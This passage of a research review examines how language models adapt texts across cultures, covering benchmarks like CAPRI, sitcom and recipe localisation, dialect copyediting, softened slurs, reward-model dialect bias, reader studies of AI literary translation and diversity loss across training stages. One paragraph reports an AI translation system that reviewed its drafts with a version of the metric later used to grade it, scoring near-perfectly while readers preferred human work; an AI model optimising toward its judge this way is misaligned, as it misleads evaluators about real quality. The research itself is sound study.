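Models can also adapt too little. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a set of 4,992 conversations for testing whether models adjust their answers to users from ten countries. In a typical conversation, a user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then asks what temperature a picture shows. The model should answer in Celsius, but if the shop were American, it should use Fahrenheit.

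The researchers separately asked the models which country the user came from. The best model from each of four families was typically right about 80% of the time after one clue, and the models were almost always right after two. But their choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user.

When Miao and colleagues instructed the models to infer the user's background before answering, the larger ones used the right units about as often as they identified the right country. Smaller models still fell short. At least the larger models, then, could already identify the country and its units, and mainly failed to connect the two. The CanMT results showed a similar gap between models' knowledge of the right rendering and their use of it.

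CAPRI also shows what models assume when they have no clues. Asked to name the user's country, they most often declined to guess, but when they did name one, it was usually the United States. Their other defaults were not consistently American. They gave prices in dollars, which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did every time, but preferred metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. The preference for dollars most likely comes from pretraining, since "USD" appears about twice as often in a large collection of web text as all the other tested currencies combined.

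The results fit two of the three effects. A model that fails to use a French reader's units domesticates too little, and one that gives that reader a price in dollars shows default-culture pull.

Units are an unusually easy test because each country has a standard answer. Manners, such as tipping, are less clear-cut. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, asked six models to work out a restaurant bill including the tip. When the researchers specified Japan, where people consider tipping rude, the models reduced the tip only slightly. That looks like a pull toward a default culture, but the prompt had asked for a tip, so leaving it out would have meant correcting the user. Good adaptation sometimes requires such a correction, as Vermeer argued about badly chosen commissions.

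### Sitcom dialogue for Indian viewers

The *Friends* study by Singh and colleagues tested models that are now old and found that they domesticated text heavily on request. Annotators marked 3,192 culture-specific items in 1,110 conversations. Llama 2 70B changed 45% of these items, while the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 changed 83% and 80%.

The most common change was to substitute an Indian equivalent. The models rarely left an item out and, like those in the *Red Chamber* audit, rarely explained one. Leaving items unexplained makes sense in a sitcom, because an explanation can spoil a joke.

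An automatic judge scored the Llama 3 models, which substituted more, higher than Llama 2 for localisation but lower for naturalness and for preserving the content. It also found slightly more stereotyping in their output, although all three models scored below 2 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). The judge's scores for content agreed only moderately with human ratings, and the researchers made this comparison for just one of the three models.

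These averages can miss what an individual substitution loses. Joey explains that Chandler's old roommate was Jewish and wishes everyone a happy Hanukkah. Adapting this for India, Llama 3 70B made the roommate Hindu and the holiday Diwali. Swapping one festival of lights for another is reasonable, but Jews are a small minority in the United States and Hindus are the majority in India, so the Indian version loses the fact that the roommate's holiday was different from most people's. A holiday celebrated by one of India's religious minorities would have kept that difference.

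The examples also contain a hint of narrowing. In one scene, all three models moved a holiday from Florida to Goa and renamed Paul as Rohan, although the prompt said not to change characters' names. In another scene, Llama 3 8B changed the name of an Italian character, Paolo, to Rohan as well. A few examples can't establish a rate, but these closely resemble the repeated names in the maths problems.

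### Jamaican couscous

People have published their own adaptations of recipes, so models' versions can be compared with human ones, a comparison the maths and sitcom studies lack. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) used human recipes for 500 dishes, with versions from 130 countries, and asked eight models for the same national versions.

People who wrote a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous combined ingredients from both cuisines. The study's example of a model's recipe used mostly Jamaican ingredients and little from the Moroccan dish. Across the whole collection, the ingredients in human adaptations most often resembled those of the dish's country of origin, while those in the models' recipes shifted toward the new country.

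However, the models received only the name of the dish, so they had no original recipe to preserve. Part of the difference could reflect what they had learned about Moroccan couscous rather than a tendency to replace it. Giving each model the full recipe would test this and be closer to how someone would use a model to adapt a text.

The recipe titles showed regional default-culture pull. Even when the prompt named the new country, models put the wrong country in 15% to 40% of titles. They tended to choose a nearby country with a better-known cuisine, replacing Tunisia with Morocco, and Taiwan and Japan with China.

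Carichon and colleagues also report that the models repeatedly used onion, garlic, salt, pepper, oil, sugar and flour. They interpret this as a move toward generic cooking, but people use a lot of onion and salt too, so it shows narrowing only if the models used these ingredients more often than the human recipes did. The models' vague entries are stronger evidence, because they wrote phrases such as "salt to taste" where human cooks distinguished black pepper from Sichuan pepper, or semolina from cassava flour.

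The researchers penalised models for repeating words, which could have made them less likely to repeat an ingredient's name after listing it. This may partly explain why some models used fewer than 20% of their listed ingredients in the instructions.

One of the eight models, Falcon-40B, had received no instruction training. On some measures, its recipes strayed less from the originals than human adaptations did, while the other models' recipes strayed more. This difference isn't good evidence that later training makes models stray further, because 44% of Falcon's recipe instructions were too short to be useful and Falcon differs from the other models in many other ways. A proper test would compare a base model with its own trained version.

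### New stories and folk tales

If a model changes only names and foods, its stories for different countries should look alike once those words are removed. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) tested this on children's stories that five models wrote about 125 topics for 193 nationalities.

A classifier trained to guess the nationality from the story did so almost perfectly for stories by GPT-4o mini. It did no better than chance once the words most closely associated with each nationality, the top 11% of the vocabulary, were removed. For the other models the figure was between 9% and 17%. The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities.

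Bhatt and colleagues conclude that models mostly insert local words into a shared template. The evidence for narrowing is good, but "template" may suggest more repetition than they found. With the local words removed, two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences. That is 83% of the overlap between two stories for the same nationality, so whether a story is for Kenya or Norway makes little difference to its phrasing beyond the local words. The method can't detect whether the plots match, because two stories can tell the same plot in different words.

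In a study by Rettberg and Wigers, summarised in *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026), GPT-4o mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same basic plot, in which someone settles a minor conflict in a small community by reconnecting with tradition. Plots can narrow in this way without any Western objects or names. A reader who saw only one Kenyan story might think it respectful of Kenyan tradition.

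These findings don't carry over directly to adaptation. Reusing a plot with changed names is a fault when a user asks for a new Indian story, but it may be the right approach when the user supplies a story and asks for a version for Indian children. An adapted text also starts with its own plot, so the model is somewhat less likely to use the plot it produces most often.

Rathore tested something closer to retelling by asking Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore then used an automatic similarity measure to compare the 54 stories with authentic texts in English translation. On average, the stories were more similar to texts from their own tradition than to texts from the other two, so the models hadn't merged the three into one generic Indian story.

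The models' outputs for different traditions had similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66, where 1 means identical. Rathore interprets this as partial homogenisation. Supporting that interpretation requires comparing these scores with the similarity among the authentic texts, which none of the study's four analyses does. The outputs were also all short prose pieces of similar length about India, which would raise their similarity even if the models had not homogenised the traditions.

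Stories scored much lower on similarity to the authentic texts when the prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali rather than English. For the Bengali tales, the score fell from 0.67 with English prompts to 0.39 with Bengali ones. But the software that measured similarity was built for English, so if the models answered in Bengali, as one would expect, the drop may be due more to the software than to the stories.

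Published studies of retelling in the stricter sense seem to be lacking. Such a study would give a model a particular folk tale, ask it to retell the tale for readers elsewhere, and compare the result with the original and with human retellings.

### Dialect and religious quotation

Rewriting within one language can remove cultural detail even when nobody mentions another audience. Arunasalam and colleagues asked 100 American crowdworkers and six models to copyedit a parent's message to a babysitter. The message contained expressions from the Pittsburgh area, such as "yinz" for "you all", "nebby" for "nosy" and "needs washed" for "needs to be washed".

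People kept the regional expressions 76% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B kept them 6% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The other three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2 70B, kept them 70% to 100% of the time.

The removals are default-culture pull, since the models moved the message toward standard American English even though it was going to someone the family knew. If many families used the same tool, the result would also be narrowing. But the prompt included a request for "proper grammar", which many people take to mean standard English. That was a reason to change "needs washed" and arguably "yinz", but hardly "nebby", which is a matter of vocabulary.

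Preference training alone doesn't explain the difference between the models, because all six had been through some form of it. Llama 2 usually kept the dialect, while its successor usually removed it. The cause could be what the judges preferred, the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, or how strictly each model follows an instruction about grammar.

The same study includes a small test of religious content. Crowdworkers and six models edited a chief executive's Fourth of July e-mail, which ended with a quotation from the Quran, to make it sound more professional. People kept the quotation 46% of the time. The four GPT and Llama models almost always kept it, Claude kept it 27% of the time and Gemini never did. Claude's behaviour changed sharply when the quotation came from another religion, a difference that would be hard to justify as professionalism.

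Deleting the quotation counts as default-culture pull because it moves the e-mail toward a secular idea of office manners, which many of the American participants evidently shared.

### Softened language

The best measurements of softening concern slurs and swearing. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 English sentences containing slang, insults or obscenities for *What's Taboo for You?* They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one three times, with no instructions about tone. Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which.

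| Rating of the original | Level | Average change after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 1 | +0.16 |
| Informal | 2 | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 3 | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 4 | −1.70 |

Chance would cause some movement toward the middle, because a sentence at the top of the scale can only go down, but it can't easily explain a fall of 1.7 levels. Nor can it easily explain why derogatory sentences fell by almost a full level when they had room to rise. In one example, two of the three paraphrases replaced a homophobic form of address with "individual". One of those two still described a sexual act in crude terms, so the model didn't treat all offensive language alike.

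This is closest to default-culture pull, toward the polite style the model uses unless told otherwise. It isn't domestication, because the prompt named no audience. It could also cause narrowing if many different insults all became "individual", but Ferrara and colleagues didn't measure that.

A milder paraphrase is harmless or welcome in most everyday uses, but in a novel or a court transcript it can falsify what somebody said. A racist character whose slurs are replaced with "individuals" is no longer recognisably racist, and slang that a community uses about itself may disappear along with the abuse. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) treats such losses as translation errors and proposes having people help select the prompt examples so that offensive expressions in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, are preserved in translation.

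The user may also have wanted the softening. The *Friends* prompt included an instruction to adapt taboo subjects, and one of its worked examples changed a kiss to a handshake. Llama 3 8B changed "You had sex, didn't you?" to "You got married, didn't you?", and Llama 3 70B changed the sex to a romantic getaway. Llama 2 70B didn't change the line. The Llama 3 versions are domestication for an imagined conservative audience, although marriage changes the plot in a way that a romantic getaway doesn't.

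Training to avoid harmful output is a plausible cause of unrequested softening, since judges who reward harmlessness would presumably prefer the paraphrase without the slur. GPT-4o mini's developer hasn't released a version from before that training, so Ferrara and colleagues couldn't test this. On the related question of refusals, *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares Llama 3, which sometimes refused to translate toxic text, with a version further fine-tuned on translation. The fine-tuned version refused less often, so at least some refusals depended on training that developers can change.

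Refusals are easier to notice than softening. GPT-4o mini refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests for a paraphrase, and someone who gets a refusal knows that the text is missing. When a model translates an insult politely, a reader who doesn't know the original language has no sign that it was softened. There seem to be no comparable measurements for violence, so it is unknown whether a model retelling a brutal folk tale would keep the brutality.

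## What raters, readers and automatic judges reward

Preference training can push adapted texts toward familiar norms only if the judges prefer familiar text or the reward model learns to score it higher. Researchers have studied both human judges and reward models, though mostly on tasks other than adaptation, and some of the results are evidence against such a preference.

### Who the judges are

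Companies say little about the people who compare answers for them, so most of what outsiders know comes from public datasets. The table's figures come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. HH is an early dataset from Anthropic's work on a helpful and harmless assistant.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
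|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People judging | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

The 115 people who labeled HH made an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons each. If one of them disliked unfamiliar words, that could have influenced hundreds of choices.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers people born in 75 countries who talked with 21 language models and rated their answers. All spoke English, and the group still leaned white, Western and educated. Before the conversations, they rated how important various qualities are in a model, and fluency, factuality and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. These ratings show that participants want fluent answers, but they don't show what participants would give up for fluency.

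The choice of judges affected which model won. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this may be noise, because random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people pick one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the American sample as a whole did at least as well as it did with a representative 100, but non-white participants did worse. A model can therefore do well on average while serving a minority worse, as with the judges who grew up with the pipa.

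People in these datasets also rate answers written for them, so a Brazilian rating an answer in Portuguese judges it as a member of the audience. If the answer were an adapted Chinese story, possibly nobody in the process would know what the original contained.

### What people in five countries chose

To compare models with the public, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. Three were hand-selected, with two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one in between. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

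The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with physical and economic security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). On the first dimension, for example, a reply to a grieving person could offer the support of their faith or just say that healing takes time.

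In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle of two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. An automatic judge placed answers by 21 models on the same scales. In English, all 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and their answers covered a region that included only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

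The 41% are the people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions, so the other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The researchers left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which removes some of the evidence that people like what models normally write. Each person's score on a dimension probably rests on seven choices or fewer, so some of the variation among people is chance.

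If preference training simply gave models the public's taste, their answers should be near the middle of both scales. They lean away from it, so either the judges were unlike the public or the lean came from something other than the judges' taste, such as pretraining data.

### Options that judges never see

Judges can only choose among the answers they are shown. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30%. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values in a single reply raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

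They then tested whether this matters for training. An automatic judge relabelled PRISM's data, always choosing the answer closer to a particular value, such as tradition. Llama models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers beat their untuned versions on that value only about half the time, according to the same judge. Models fine-tuned on the more diverse sets of answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied the same criterion in both cases, so the difference came from the sets of answers it chose from.

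The same could happen in translation. If all four versions of a sentence say "a lute", the judges' choice can't reflect their opinion of "a pipa". Any bias in the model that writes the options can therefore survive preference training, even when the judges don't share it.

Most answers in Community Alignment come from the more diverse method, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. Those explanations could show how often people mention cultural detail, although the dataset contains chatbot conversations rather than adapted content.

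### Reward models and cultural knowledge

Reward models can also have their own weaknesses. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test with 8,576 questions about ten cultures. Each question has one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-235B, a general language model used as a judge, scored highest at 76.5%. The best ordinary reward model, which outputs a single score, reached 73.0%. Questions about values were the hardest.

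The researchers produced CARB's wrong answers by giving models reference material from a mismatched culture, so it tests whether a reward model can detect a banjo where there should be a pipa, but not whether it prefers "a lute" to "a pipa, a Chinese lute", since both would be acceptable answers.

In a follow-up test, the researchers took answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and changed either the central cultural fact or something superficial, such as the wording, the language or an explicit mention of the culture's name. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits, so training a language model on those scores could teach it to write "traditional Chinese" often without getting the cultural facts right.

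Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used 17 different reward models to train the same SFT model. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in how well the resulting models did on cultural tests, while their scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. Because the starting model was the same each time, this is fairly direct evidence that the choice of reward model affects how a model handles cultural content. However, the tests mostly measured cultural knowledge and relevance, not whether a model kept culture-specific items when adapting a text.

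### Reward models and dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether reward models favour dominant norms. It examined how 17 reward models score African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used rules to convert 1,843 examples from a standard benchmark, mostly in mainstream American English, into AAL. Another test used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people.

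The table gives some results as Cohen's d, which divides the average difference in scores by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Picking the better of two answers | Accuracy averaged 4 percentage points lower in AAL, with a significant drop for 12 of 17 reward models |
| Scoring the same answer in both varieties, converted by rules | All 17 favoured mainstream English (d from 0.44 to 1.03) |
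| Scoring pairs written by people | Six favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no significant preference |
| Scoring replies to a prompt in AAL | All 17 favoured a mainstream reply (d from 0.34 to 0.85) |

The large effects all come from text converted by rules. In earlier validation of the pronunciation rules, AAL speakers rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one converted answer contains the spelling "uploat". The reward models may therefore have penalised strange text as well as dialect. The human-written pairs have a different problem, because the mainstream versions were translations of AAL originals and the reward models saw no prompt. Mire and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. A test with natural AAL answers to ordinary prompts would be more convincing.

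If the bias is real, training could magnify it. Suppose a reward model scores a mainstream reply just 0.2 points higher than an equally good reply in AAL. With β at 0.1, the formula from earlier multiplies the odds of the mainstream reply by e², or about 7.4. A model that had replied in AAL half the time would then do so about 12% of the time. This shift would be default-culture pull for a user who writes in AAL. The same pressure might explain why some models removed "yinz" and "nebby" from the babysitter's message, though nobody has tested reward models on Pittsburgh speech.

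### Readers of translated novels

Studies of readers better show what people want from a translation. For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 keen readers of fiction. Each read the openings of two recent French, Polish or Japanese novels, in both a published English translation by a human and one by a system of AI agents using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The openings ran to about 8,000 words.

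After reading both the human and the AI version, people preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they clearly preferred the human version, choosing it 522 times out of 772. Depending on the book, they preferred the AI version in 4% to 88% of passages. The two readers of each book agreed on an overall favourite for only six of the 15 novels.

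Smoothness was the most common reason readers gave for preferring the human translation, mentioned in 15 of the 19 cases. One reader of a Polish novel disliked the AI's "his legs refuse obedience" and preferred the human translator's "your legs won't do what they're told to". That reader wanted idiomatic English, a form of domestication in wording, and the human translator provided it. A preference for fluent text therefore doesn't necessarily favour what a model writes by default.

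Only a few comments concern culture-specific items, and they are mixed. Readers preferred the AI's "bento containers", the more Japanese version, to the human translator's "plastic containers". One reader found the Latin phrase "manu militari" out of place in a translation from French and preferred a plain description of a man in uniform. Another complained that the AI had not adapted some things for cultural differences.

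All of these readers belonged to the audience culture, and they judged the English without comparing it with the original. If both translations had said "plastic containers", the readers would have had no reason to notice that the bento was missing. Readers from the source culture may want something else. In Wang and Di's audit, Chinese raters cared more than Japanese raters about faithfulness to the source culture. Expertise also matters, since the Japanese students and professors in that audit disagreed about readability.

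Ferstler and colleagues also ran a small test in other languages, in which five readers compared human and AI translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese. The readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. Several complained that the AI had adapted the wording too little and followed the source language too closely.

### Automatic judges

Automatic scores can conflict with readers' judgments even on which translation is better. All three automatic methods that Ferstler and colleagues tried scored the AI translations above the human ones, and the scores were negatively correlated with readers' choices. Griebel and Underwood suspect that one of these methods, COMET-KIWI, rewards closeness to the source's wording. Another, LiTransProQA, uses a language model to answer questions about a translation's literary quality. It gave the AI versions an average of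 0.996 out of 1 and the human versions 0.920.

The translation system earned that near-perfect score because it had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review its own drafts and decide which ones to revise, so it was working toward much the same criteria that were later used to grade it. Readers still preferred the human translations. Preference training carries the same risk, because a model can learn to score very well with its judge without getting better for readers.

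Developers rely on automatic judges partly because experts are scarce. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) gives this reason for using four language models to evaluate its trained translation models. The judges agreed moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.62, but a shared bias could also produce such agreement.

Studies of creative writing suggest what a shared bias might look like. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models judging short stories favoured their own writing, and that their scores didn't track people's most subjective ratings. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges compared a science-fiction passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau with an AI rewrite. They picked the rewrite 30 times out of 38 when they weren't told who had written it, and one dismissed Queneau's version as more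 like a parody of the genre. This looks like a preference for convention, but labels also affected the choice. The judges picked the rewrite 18 times out of 39 when the researchers labelled it as AI-generated, and 33 times out of 39 when they labelled it as human.

Automatic judges can do much better when they are told what the translation is for. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the source, the translation and an instruction describing the audience and purpose. The model's quality ratings correlated with native speakers' at above 0.86 in French and Indonesian, and at 0.73 or higher in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian.

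### Likely text and preferred text

A Swedish dataset provides evidence that models do not always lean toward the audience's norms. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, collected 600 subtitle sentences that an older translation program had put into translationese, wording that carries traces of the source language. A Swedish annotator wrote a more idiomatic version of each. For "I had an old bone to pick with you", the program wrote about choosing a bone, while the annotator used a Swedish idiom about an unplucked goose.

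The researchers then measured which version 16 small models gave the higher probability, averaging log-probability over each sentence's length so that longer sentences weren't penalised. Without the English sentence in the prompt, the models gave the idiomatic version the higher probability in 46% to 58% of cases. With the English sentence but no surrounding dialogue, the range fell to 32% to 49%. Adding earlier lines of dialogue helped, and the best model reached 57% with five lines. Models also tended to favour GPT-5's translations over the annotator's, but this is weaker evidence because a second annotator considered GPT-5's version at least as good in nearly half the cases.

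Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. Eight of the models were tuned versions of the other eight. Without the English sentence, tuning raised the share of idiomatic choices in six of the eight pairs. With that sentence, tuning raised the share in four pairs and lowered it in four.

However, a likelihood measures how expected a text is in its context, while a judge decides which of two texts is better. Someone may expect a colleague to use a cliché and still prefer a fresh phrase. Likewise, a model might choose the goose if asked which translation is better, even though it assigns the bone a higher likelihood.

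An answer's likelihood also differs from its DPO reward, which depends on how much training has changed the answer's probability relative to the reference model. Suppose training raises the probability of the goose from 0.001 to 0.003 and leaves the bone at 0.010. The bone is still more likely, but the goose has the higher reward because its probability has tripled.

Likelihood could still influence judgments through typicality bias. If judges favour text to which a model assigns high probability, and the literal version is more probable once the English is visible, the bias would favour literal translation over domestication in these cases. It therefore wouldn't always push a translation toward the audience's norms.

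In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose between human-written text and a machine-translated version in 30 languages. It chose the machine version more often in languages with less training data. Judges also tended to prefer text that was more predictable from its English translation and whose internal representation was closer to English. These are correlations, but they suggest that an automatic judge could reward English-sounding text most in the languages with the fewest resources to correct it.

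### The preference nobody has isolated

Readers' preference for smooth, clear prose is well documented, at least among people who read novels in English, but their preference for familiar cultural content is mostly assumed. The two are easy to confuse because familiar items often appear in smoother sentences. For example, a reader who chooses "speak of the devil" over a clumsy translation of the Chinese saying about Cao Cao may prefer the familiar idiom, the smoother wording, or both.

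Separating the effect of the cultural item from the effect of writing quality would require pairs of equally well-written versions that differ only in the item, such as "She is playing a lute" and "She is playing a pipa, a Chinese lute". Experiments that test the judges behind preference training this way seem to be lacking. They would need readers from both cultures, and some of those readers would need to see the original, because people who see only "a lute" can't object to a change they don't know about.

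## Comparing models before and after training stages

Comparing one model before and after preference training can show what changed, even if nobody knows exactly what the judges preferred. Ideally, a researcher would ask the base model, the SFT version and the preference-trained version to adapt the same stories for the same readers, then count the culture-specific items each version kept. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers have instead compared training stages on dialects, opinions, summaries, stories and ordinary translations. These results are relevant to all three effects, but applying them to adapted texts takes some inference.

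### Dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral 7B families. The models are old, but their developers released most intermediate versions, so the researchers could often see which stage produced a change.

The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain giveaway words. The players spoke American, Nigerian or Indian English, and the models had to guess the word. The base models guessed only about 5% to 8% of the words, with almost no difference between dialects. SFT raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. OpenChat, another SFT version of Mistral, gained 36, 28 and 20 points. Preference training changed accuracy much less. It significantly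 improved one model's accuracy on American English and made no significant difference to another's on any dialect.

Most of the gap between dialects therefore appeared at SFT. This resembles default-culture pull, because the models became best at understanding Americans, although they improved for speakers of all three dialects. The test doesn't show how the models would treat dialect when rewriting a text.

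Later training also helped with other languages, even though the developers had mainly English-speaking users in mind. On a reading comprehension test in nine languages, most models improved in most languages, and none got significantly worse in any. Results on a question-answering test were mixed. Tülu 2, whose SFT data was 13% non-English, improved in six of the nine languages. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9% English, got worse in six. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which had 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's. These differences suggest that the choice of SFT examples mattered more than preference training.

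The opinion results bear more directly on the question of dominant norms. Ryan and colleagues compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with the answers of people in seven countries. The table shows how much more Llama 2's answers agreed with those of Americans than with those of people in three other countries, before and after the training that produced Llama 2 Chat.

| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
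|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other chat models shifted in a similar direction. Agreement with Germans and Australians hardly changed relative to agreement with Americans, so the shift was toward Western opinions generally. This is fairly good evidence that post-training strengthens the pull toward a default culture, at least in survey answers. But the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat was never public, so the figures in the table combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

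Ryan and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's bias carries over to the model it trains. They took 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind Starling, one of the chat models, score answers naming 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched how favourably Americans viewed other countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Starling itself ranked countries much as its base model did, rather than as the reward model did, probably because such questions rarely came up during preference training.

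By contrast, in the experiment that trained one SFT model with 17 different reward models, the reward models' cultural accuracy strongly predicted the trained models' scores on cultural tests. The two results are compatible if a reward mainly affects a model's behavior on topics that appear in the training prompts. A reward model could then score lutes above pipas without changing a model's translations much, as long as the training prompts didn't involve similar choices.

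### Which stage reduces variety

Researchers have disagreed about which training stage causes narrowing. In an early experiment that Skobelev and colleagues summarise, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both when models summarised one text repeatedly and when they summarised different texts. They found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. In later studies, researchers attributed narrowing in stories to DPO and narrowing in reasoning tasks to SFT.

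Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3 7B from each stage of training. The model's Think and Instruct lines both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but with different data. The researchers generated sixteen answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

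| After this stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 38% | 34% |

In the Think line, almost all of the loss of variety came at SFT, while in the Instruct line, DPO removed more than a third of the variety that SFT had left. The two lines ended up with similar amounts of variety, so comparing only the finished models would not have shown this difference.

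The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think version, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Its variety fell to 38% in the first round of SFT, then rose to 62% in the second, which used examples from a wider range of sources. SFT can therefore restore some variety as well as remove it.

Most of Think's SFT examples were reasoning traces and answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which is the most likely reason for the large initial drop. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been preference-trained, so some of the narrowing at Think's SFT stage could have come from that training.

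Instruct's large drop in variety at the DPO stage is the best evidence here that preference training reduces variety. To test whether the judges' choices caused the drop, a researcher could repeat the stage with the chosen and rejected answers randomly swapped. If the model lost just as much variety, the judges' choices couldn't explain the drop. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Think's variety less because Think had little left to lose, but the two model lines also used different preference pairs.

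DPO reduced Instruct's variety most on summarising and reasoning about code. Summarising is probably the closest of the 15 tasks to adaptation, because the model works from a text that someone else wrote. However, the study measured variety only across repeated answers to the same prompt, and an editor adapting a thousand stories would care more about variety across different texts.

In story writing, developers get better-rated stories in exchange for less variety. Sixteen stories by the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. An automatic judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but won only about half the comparisons.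 Someone who needs one good story would reasonably choose the less varied model.

Counting distinct words can make this narrowing look like an increase in variety. Think's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, even though they were more alike in meaning. The adapted maths problems, by contrast, lost names, which narrowed their vocabulary. Variety of vocabulary and variety of meaning therefore need separate measurements.

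Some lost variety is also welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Adaptations have no set of correct answers to check against, so a human reader would have to separate lost mistakes from lost alternatives.

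### Narrowing through imitation alone

Fine-tuning a model on people's own answers can also make its responses less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on responses to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They then prompted each model to answer as people from 14 countries, giving each person's age, sex, social class and other details.

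The diversity score measures how much answers differ between personas from different countries. If a Nigerian persona answers 1 on a four-point scale and an Australian persona answers 3, the answers are two steps apart out of a possible three, which scores 67 out of 100. The final score averages many such comparisons.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning without US and Australian data |
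|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
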